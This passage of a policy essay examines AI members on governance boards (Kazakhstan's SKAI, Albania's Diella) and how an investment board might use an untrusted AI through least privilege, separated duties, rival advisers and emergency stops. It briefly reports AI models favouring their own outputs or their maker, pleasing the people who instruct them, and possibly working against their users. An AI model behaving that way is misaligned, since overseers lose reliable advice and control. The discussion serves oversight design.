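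The fund has since described SKAI more modestly. Another part of the railway company's prospectus, *Relationship with the Government*, calls it an additional member that the shareholder appointed "on a pilot basis". Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* calls it a platform used in the board's work. The wording matters to anyone trying to hold the board to account, because a platform has none of a director's duties.

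### Counting to eight

Official counts of the board include SKAI. According to *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025), a notice from the Kazakh stock exchange (KASE), the board had six members the day before SKAI's election. One more person joined in December, and Samruk-Kazyna (2025) then gave the total as eight, which is correct only if SKAI is counted. In May 2026, after another change, KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) stated that the board "consists of eight people", though the eight members were seven people and SKAI.

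The fund doesn't count SKAI as independent, though. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists four independent directors, all human, and SKAI only as a member. This is a sensible change from the original announcement. SKAI runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the companies the fund owns, and the fund is building assistants for its own managers under the same name. A human director with those connections would have trouble qualifying as independent.

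The vote could have mattered in those first months. The person who joined in December took part in none of that year's remaining meetings, so at most six people voted alongside SKAI at any meeting in 2025. If they had split three to three, SKAI would have decided the matter. If each of the six independently supports a proposal with probability $p$, the chance of such a split is

$$20\,p^3(1-p)^3.$$

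When members are as likely to oppose a proposal as support it, this probability is 31%. When each supports nine proposals in ten, it falls to 1.5%. The true figure is probably lower still, since members talk to each other and the Prime Minister is the chair. Most of SKAI's influence, if it has any, must come from what it tells the other members before they vote.

It may not have much. IT specialists who spoke to the news agency Fergana called the appointment "a publicity stunt", although one thought the system could be useful with well-organised data. On 1 December 2026 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev criticised the fund for ineffective boards, bureaucracy and corruption, and the government appointed a new chief executive. The problems were older than SKAI and one pilot could hardly have fixed them, so the criticism doesn't show that SKAI failed. But the president's remedies still hold the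 managers accountable. Kemelova reports that the government must assess their performance by the end of March 2027 and that their pay has to reflect results, neither of which could apply to SKAI.

### A virtual minister in Albania

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, until then an assistant on the government's website for public services, as a virtual minister that would make public procurement free of corruption. The decree, as the president issued it, made Rama himself responsible for setting up Diella and making it work. The Constitutional Court considered the matter in 2026.

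This is better than leaving the question open, because Parliament knows whom to summon and Rama can lose his job. But a prime minister is responsible for the whole government, and can't know why one company lost a contract to resurface a road. The losing bidder needs someone who set the criteria, can see how Diella applied them and can reverse the result. Thompson's objection to blaming whoever is at the top applies here, because a leader can accept responsibility for everything without anyone learning what went wrong.

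The title could also make corruption harder to see. Albanian officials can still favour a bidder by writing the criteria to suit it or by choosing which documents the system reads. If the public believes that a machine awards the contracts, it may stop scrutinising these officials, who would risk being named if they rigged a tender by hand.

### Observers without a vote

Most institutions that include an AI in their meetings avoid these legal problems by giving it no vote. According to Ospanov, Aiden Insight, the observer at Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company, follows the directors' discussion live, identifies themes, and offers analysis and proposals. Lloyds is running its system as a pilot. At both companies, the directors make every decision, and it is legally clear who the directors are.

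Voting and advising are harder to tell apart in practice. A fund-services executive told Birchall that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is normally the chair's job. An AI that settles a tied argument has done what SKAI could have done with its vote, but the minutes will show only that the directors agreed.

In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital firm in Hong Kong, announced that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board. Bana and Julka write that it assessed biotech investments on more than 50 risk factors, helped save the firm from collapse and earned a vote on investments. If a firm agrees not to invest unless its software approves, its human directors made that rule and can repeal it. Calling the software a director brings publicity and takes attention away from the people who chose the risk factors.

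### Does a seat hide responsibility or reveal influence?

The best argument for giving an AI a formal seat is that it creates a public record. Anyone can look up when SKAI joined the board and how many meetings it attended, but people outside Lloyds can't find out how often its directors followed the AI's analysis. A director who consults a chatbot the night before a meeting may leave no record at all. If the AI will influence the decision anyway, it seems better for the committee to know. A seat also prompts useful questions about conflicts of interest and access to papers that a board might never ask about a piece of software.

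But attendance is a poor measure of influence. The public knows that SKAI took part in six meetings, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. To find out, an investigator would need the papers SKAI received, its recommendations, and a record of what members thought before and after hearing them. A board could keep the same records for an AI that isn't a director and only answers written questions. That would probably be easier, since the questions and answers are already in writing.

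Giving an AI a vote makes responsibility harder to trace. Suppose the investment board gives its AI one of its nine votes, and the sale of the water company passes by five to four with the AI in the majority. The four people who opposed the sale are blameless, and each of the four who supported it can say that it would have failed without the AI's vote. A five-vote majority would normally include five people who can be held responsible, but this one includes only four, and the committee has nobody to dismiss for the fifth vote.

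One remedy would be to make a named board member answer for the AI's vote as if it were her own. She would then either take the blame for a vote she couldn't change or, if she could change it, effectively have two votes. Either way, this is worse than letting the AI advise and leaving all nine votes with people.

Supporters of giving an AI a board seat could reply that boards won't keep good records of an AI adviser unless the law makes them, whereas the minutes automatically include a director. That is a fair worry about directors' private use of chatbots, which nobody currently has to disclose in most boardrooms. But it is a weak reason to give an AI a vote rather than require disclosure, because directors would still have their private chatbots after the official AI took its seat.

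A usable record of each important decision at the fund would contain the exact instruction to the AI, the model version, the papers the AI read and its full answer. It would also contain each member's view before reading that answer, and the name of the person who had the authority and time to reject it. Members may resist writing down their first thoughts, since a court or a newspaper might see them. The board could seal those notes for a few years, or keep them only for decisions above a certain size.

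Before anything goes wrong, the board can check whether the record is good enough. It could give an outsider the files on ten old decisions and ask her to identify who proposed each one, what the AI contributed and who could have stopped it. If she has to interview staff to find out, a parliamentary committee will have to as well, and by then the analyst who remembers may have left.

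## How can an institution use an AI that it does not trust?

Good records help a committee after a bad decision. To limit the damage in advance, the investment board can borrow methods from computer security, where engineers have long had to build systems from parts that may fail or misbehave.

These engineers call a component "trusted" if its failure would break the system's security, whether or not it deserves anyone's confidence. A component is "untrusted" if the system can withstand its misbehavior. If the fund's AI sends orders straight to the stock exchange, it is a trusted component, even if the nine members are suspicious of it. If a separate program rejects every order above a fixed size, the fund no longer has to trust the AI to avoid huge trades. It has to trust the program instead, but that program can be short enough for a person to read every line.

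### Limiting what the AI can reach

The classic advice is the principle of least privilege, one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Every program and user should have only the access needed to do the job. This limits the damage from an accident, and if something goes wrong, investigators have fewer programs and users to check. The military rule of "need to know" is the same idea.

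Least privilege conflicts with the argument that an embedded AI should learn the institution's unwritten purposes. An AI that reads all the minutes may learn those purposes, but it also learns things irrelevant to most of the questions it answers. The board can compromise by choosing which papers to give the AI for each decision. For example, it can share the minutes about the water company when it discusses that company, and never share the file on a member's illness.

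Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, Saltzer and Schroeder recommend listing what a program may open and refusing everything else. If someone forgets to list a document the AI needs, the AI can't do its work and somebody notices the same day. If the fund instead lists what the AI may not open, a forgotten document stays exposed and probably nobody notices. Saltzer and Schroeder meant their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a board may have good reason to break one, but it should do so knowingly.

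Access also matters because an AI can do harm while following instructions. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write in its own directory, where it stored statistics. The same directory held Tymshare's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put some of its output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

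Hardy thought the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and the company, and no way to specify which it was using. Tymshare first added a command for switching between them, but some programs turned out to need authority from more than two sources. Hardy preferred "capabilities", which combine the name of a file with permission to use it. Users could then direct output only to files they had permission to change themselves.

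An embedded AI would have many users with different permissions. Suppose an analyst who isn't allowed to read the board's private minutes innocently asks why the board postponed a sale. The AI reads those minutes for board members, so it might tell her. To prevent this, the fund's software could give the AI only documents that the person asking is allowed to open. An outside AI that keeps nothing between questions is much less likely to cause this problem.

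How tightly the fund should limit the AI depends on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends stricter limits on actions that cannot be undone, such as a financial trade, than on drafting an email. It also suggests that tasks requiring little background are easier to give to less trusted parties. Checking a bond calculation, for example, needs one spreadsheet, while advice on how much risk savers should bear needs far more context and is hard to check.

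### Two keys and divided duties

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend separation of privilege, which means requiring two keys held by different people for an important action. This prevents a single accident or betrayal from being enough to trigger the action. Bank safe-deposit boxes and the systems for firing nuclear weapons work this way.

The protection depends on the two people failing for different reasons. If two analysts each miss a bad valuation one time in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, a bad valuation gets past both one time in a hundred. If the second analyst signs whatever the first signs, a bad valuation still gets through one time in ten. Two copies of the same AI may miss the same errors, in which case the second copy adds little protection.

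David Clark and David Wilson described a related safeguard, separation of duties, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). A company splits a transaction into steps and gives them to different people. One employee orders the goods, another records their arrival and a third approves the payment, so a dishonest employee would need a colleague's help to make the company pay for goods that never arrived. The method fails when employees collude, so Clark and Wilson suggested assigning people to the steps at random to make collusion harder.

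In the fund, the AI shouldn't choose the papers for its own analysis, grade its past forecasts or place the trades it recommends. An AI could do any one of these small jobs well, but if it did them all, a mistake in its analysis could pass through every later step with no one else checking for it.

Research on AI control applies the same approach to capable AI models. Researchers plan as if a model might work against its users, and have people and more trusted software limit what it can do. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that some methods for managing untrustworthy employees also work for AI. But *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that while AIs need broad access, as employees do, they can also outnumber the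 people guarding against them, as outside attackers do. One AI advising a nine-member board is much easier to guard against than thousands of agents inside an AI company.

### A test on 474 writing tasks

In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) divided the work of writing documents among AI agents. The Composer drafted a text from source documents. The Corroborator compared the draft with the sources and sent it back if any claim lacked support. The Critic, which could not see the sources, then judged whether the draft was clear and did what the user had asked. It scored the draft out of 100, and the Composer kept revising until the score reached about 85.

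The Critic had no access to the sources because a reader who knows that good evidence exists may not notice that the draft fails to present it. Human organisations try to prevent this by asking reviewers not to look things up. Here the software gave the Critic no way to open the sources, so nobody had to rely on it to obey such a request.

The agents completed 327 of the 474 tasks (69%), at an average cost of $0.29. The Corroborator rejected 52% of the 733 documents it checked. In 98 tasks with complete scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points between the first draft and the last. In one impossible task, a user asked for a literature review but supplied only a list of search results. The Composer first invented themes, then produced a plain list of the papers, which scored 28. Its fourth attempt, which scored 85, refused to invent anything and offered alternatives.

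These results are encouraging, but they don't show that dividing the work caused any improvement. Waites had no comparison group in which a single agent did everything, and says such comparisons should come next. All the agents were Claude 4.5 models, AI gave all the scores, and people supervised throughout. The agents also wrote the paper about themselves. The paper presents the refusal as a product of the institution's design, but the agents had read about institutional design beforehand.

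Two of the figures are weaker evidence than they look. A checker that accepted or rejected documents at random, with equal odds, would also produce the nearly even split that Waites treats as a sign of real quality control. Because the Composer stopped once a draft scored well, final scores would exceed first scores even if the Critic's marks were partly random. People would have to check a sample of the Corroborator's verdicts to find out how often it was right.

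The fund could divide access in the same way at little expense. One AI would check an investment paper against the records. Another would see only the paper and list what a member couldn't understand or verify from it. An analyst could plant a few errors in old papers to test whether either AI finds them.

### Microsoft's two proposals

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies should treat advanced AI models as insider risks (Nadella, 2026). His reason was that a capable insider can do damage by mistake or after an attacker takes control of it, and he didn't claim that the models are malicious. Companies already limit powerful employees' privileges and log what they do, and he wants them to do the same with AI. A supplier's assurances don't relieve the customer of responsibility.

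Nadella set out seven principles:

- No important outcome should depend on a single model, and no model should check its own work.
- Every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter.
- Companies should keep testing the whole system, including how it copes with failures and attacks.
- Each organisation should set its own limits on a model's access and actions.
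- Auditors should not have to rely on evidence that the audited model controls.
- An authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task.
- After a failure, companies should promptly tell the people affected and share what went wrong.

Nadella warned against a company using one opaque model to watch another, because it can't understand the monitoring model either. The controls on what a model can reach would therefore sit outside the model (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*).

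Nadella's advice is mostly sound security practice applied to a new kind of insider. He offers no test of it, and Microsoft would gain if customers followed it, because the company sells software for managing companies' AI. The emergency brake is also not enough on its own, because a board that depends on its AI will hesitate to use the brake.

Microsoft's other proposal is meant to make the model itself behave better. On 14 September 2026, the company published a draft code of conduct for the models it builds, according to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026). *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the draft bans certain actions and that Microsoft asked for comments on it. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) adds that the draft ranks human control above capability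 and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody knows how well its models would follow it. Even if they follow it well, the board would still need outside limits, since it can't tell from the code whether a particular model has learned the draft. But if a model stops and reports problems, those limits are easier to run because staff have fewer blocked actions to investigate.

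### Writing down views before hearing the AI

A nine-member board can still be persuaded by an AI's bad argument, even if outside limits can stop a bad trade. The simplest protection is for each member to write down a view and a reason for it before reading the AI's answer. This addresses automation bias and gives the board a record of whether the advice changed members' views.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this kind of safeguard with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their designs made people think before relying on an AI, for instance by having them answer first. Taken together, the designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the advice did. People rated the most effective designs worst, so a board that judged the practice by how members felt about it might well drop it.

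People can also become too attached to their first answer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. If the AI is usually right, the harm from this stubbornness could outweigh the benefit of independent judgment.

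The nine members could reduce the attachment by keeping their first notes private until after the vote, so that they can change their minds without losing face. They could also write down a probability and the fact most likely to change it. A member who writes "60% for selling, unless the debt falls due before 2030" knows what to look for in the AI's answer. At ten minutes each, the notes take the members an hour and a half in total per decision, which is reasonable for a large sale but far too much for a routine one.

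### Rival advisers

A board that hears only one well-argued case may accept it for lack of another. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explained in *Advocates* (1999) why two partisans can serve a decision-maker better than one impartial investigator.

In the model, nobody can see how hard an investigator works, so her pay can depend only on the decision. Suppose the fund can sell its stake in the water company, buy more or do nothing. A search for reasons to sell succeeds with probability $x$, and so does a search for reasons to buy. The board does nothing if both searches succeed, because the reasons cancel out, or if neither does.

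An investigator who gets a bonus whenever the board acts has a chance $x$ of earning it after one search, and $2x(1-x)$ after both. The second search therefore adds only

$$x(1-2x),$$

which is zero when $x$ is one half and negative when it is higher. She stops halfway, because more work could undo what she has found. Paying her when the board does nothing wouldn't help, since she could earn that bonus by staying at home. An advocate who gets a bonus only if the fund sells raises her chance from zero to $x(1-x)$ by searching, or 25% when $x$ is one half, even if a rival is searching for reasons to buy.

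An AI isn't paid a bonus, so most of this argument doesn't carry over. The better reason to use rival AIs is that models from different suppliers are less likely to make the same mistake, and each is instructed to look for the other's mistakes. Waites cites an experiment by Irving and colleagues (2018) in which a simple program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59% of the time without debate, and 89% of the time when two debating programs chose the pixels. But the debaters could only point to real pixels. Two AIs arguing about a water company could both misstate its debts, so the board should make them cite records that an analyst can open.

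Advocates also hide inconvenient evidence, as Dewatripont and Tirole recognised, and they can make a lopsided question look balanced. If the case for selling is overwhelming, a skilful argument for keeping the stake may only confuse people. The board can limit this by asking a third party, preferably an analyst, how strong each case is. The AI costs very little, but the method demands a lot of the members' attention, so it may be best to save it for decisions where their first notes already disagree, or where all nine agree suspiciously fast.

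### A voice, or a limited share of the decision

A board that lets an AI speak but not vote avoids votes that nobody can answer for. It gives up almost nothing by withholding the vote and keeps some of the benefit of embedding the AI, since AI facilitators helped groups agree on the right candidate in the trial by Córdova and colleagues.

The AI's voice may still carry too much weight. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where large differences in rank or experience can stop junior people from voicing concerns. A member who knows little about bonds may hesitate to question the AI for the same reason. The AI, in turn, may not challenge the chair, because models tend to please the people who instruct them. The board could have the AI speak only after every member has spoken, and ask it each time for the best objection to the chair's view. This would make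 meetings longer, and members may have made up their minds before they hear the AI's most useful fact.

For decisions about amounts, the board can give the AI a fixed weight. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, combines the AI's recommendation with one from a method that the organisation has already checked:

$$u = \alpha\,u_{\text{AI}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{ref}}.$$

If the AI recommends holding 70% in stocks, the checked method recommends 50%, and $\alpha$ is 0.25, the fund holds 55%. The weight $\alpha$ rises as evidence of the AI's reliability improves and falls as it worsens. The AI's stated confidence has little effect on it. In Dixon's simulations, this rule beat five simpler ones when the AI was fragile, improving or good, but a rule that switched quickly back to the checked method did better when the AI was persistently poor. Dixon scored every rule by a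 measure of good governance he had designed, which probably favoured his own rule.

The earlier example of an adviser with an unknown preference gap gives another test. The gap was 0.1 nine times in ten and 0.9 otherwise, and the board's own best guess was 0.5. If the board gives the AI's choice a weight $\alpha$ and its own guess the rest, its average loss is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{12} + 0.09\,\alpha^2.$$

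The best weight is about 0.48, which gives a loss of 0.043. That is roughly half the loss from ignoring the adviser or handing it the decision entirely, but more than the 0.025 from letting the adviser choose freely below a ceiling of 0.75. An AI that anticipated the discount could also exaggerate to cancel it. So a fixed limit is the better safeguard when the board knows which way the AI might err, and a weight is more useful when the board doesn't know, though neither helps with a yes-or-no question.

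### Keeping the AI out of questions about AI

The fund votes its shares in AI companies, and one of those companies may supply the fund's own AI. That AI could favour its maker even if nobody intended it to. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that language models tended to score their own writing above other texts that human judges rated equally good. Those models are old, and preferring one's own prose is much less serious than protecting one's maker. But the finding is still a reason not to ask a model whether the fund should renew the contract for it.

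Company boards already send observers out of the room for sensitive items. The fund could exclude an AI more reliably by never giving it the papers for those items, but the nine would then lose technical help on some of their most technical questions. A competitor's AI would restore that help but could introduce the opposite bias.

The exclusion also has to be narrow, because nearly every large company now uses AI, and barring the adviser from anything involving AI would leave it with little to do. The board could exclude the adviser from decisions about its supplier's contract, tests of the adviser's own performance, and votes at companies that build AI. On those votes, the adviser could still look for factual errors in a company's report, since an analyst can confirm an error without trusting the AI that found it.

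### Expiry dates and second suppliers

Institutions often keep an arrangement because nobody proposes to end it. With an expiry date, the AI's role ends unless the board votes to renew it. If renewal needed six of the board's nine votes, any four members could end the arrangement.

American states have tried this with their own agencies. In 1976 Colorado passed a "sunset law", under which agencies would close on a set date unless the legislature renewed them. Many states copied it, but several later dropped or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and rarely led to the closure of anything important. The fund's renewals could become just as routine. To avoid this, the board should decide at the start what standard the AI must meet, and have someone outside the team that runs the AI report whether it did. It should also set the expiry date in a quiet month, since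 losing the system during a market crash could do more harm than keeping a mediocre one.

Changing suppliers on a schedule reduces dependence on one company, and a new model may reveal faults that everyone had got used to. But as with inspectors, rotation loses knowledge. Auditors are a closer comparison, because they too are outside firms paid by the client. Geiger and Raghunandan (2002), in *Auditor Tenure and Audit Reporting Failures*, studied companies that went bankrupt and found that auditors were more likely to have failed to give a warning in their early years with a client.

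The fund could get most of the benefit by giving a second supplier a small share of the work. If the second supplier's system writes 20 of the fund's 200 monthly papers, the staff stay familiar with it and can compare the two systems. The fund pays for two contracts and some duplicated checking, but it can change supplier without starting from nothing.

### Practice without the AI

None of these arrangements helps much if people have forgotten how to do the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments fairly well. They had more trouble with the thinking, such as keeping track of where the aircraft was and recognising when an instrument had failed.

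This suggests that an investment board should practise judgement more than calculation. The trial shutdown described earlier tests whether the analysts can produce papers, but the nine board members need practice too, because an AI that summarises every paper takes over part of their job. At one meeting in twelve, they could read the original papers, draft the questions themselves and decide without AI.

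Decisions at that meeting may be slower and somewhat worse, so the chair should choose ones the board can revisit. The study of pilots was small and tested what they had retained, so it doesn't show how much practice is enough. The board could learn this by asking an outsider to compare the questions members raise at these meetings from year to year.

### How the nine could run one decision

Suppose the board is deciding whether to sell the water company stake. It could divide the work as follows.

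| Participant | Sees | May do |
|---|---|---|
| First analyst | All the fund's records on the company | Choose the papers |
| Two AIs from different suppliers | The chosen papers | Argue for and against selling |
| Second analyst | The records and both arguments | Check the facts cited |
| Nine members | Everything | Write first views, question the AIs, vote |
| Trading staff | The board's order | Place the trade |
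| Order-checking software | The trade and the fund's limits | Block a trade that exceeds them |

The first analyst has more influence than her rank suggests, since both AIs would miss whatever she left out. She could, for example, omit the parliamentary committee's request to keep the stake, and it would be overlooked again. The second analyst should therefore search the records before looking at the first one's selection. If the two analysts each spend two days on the work and each member spends an extra hour, the fund uses about a week of staff time, which is little for a sale that could double a region's water bills.

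Rebalancing the portfolio each day needs only a few of these parts. The board can't write down its views on hundreds of small trades, and it can reverse most of the trades the next day at little cost. Order limits, a log that the AI can't edit, and a person with authority to stop trading would cover most of the risk.

If all this is too much for the members, they should keep the order limits and the rule against an AI vote, which cost almost nothing, and keep writing down their first views on large decisions. The fund can add rival advocates and a second supplier later. Practice at working without the AI is expensive, but the board shouldn't cut it, because an expiry date or an emergency brake is little use to people who can't work without the AI.
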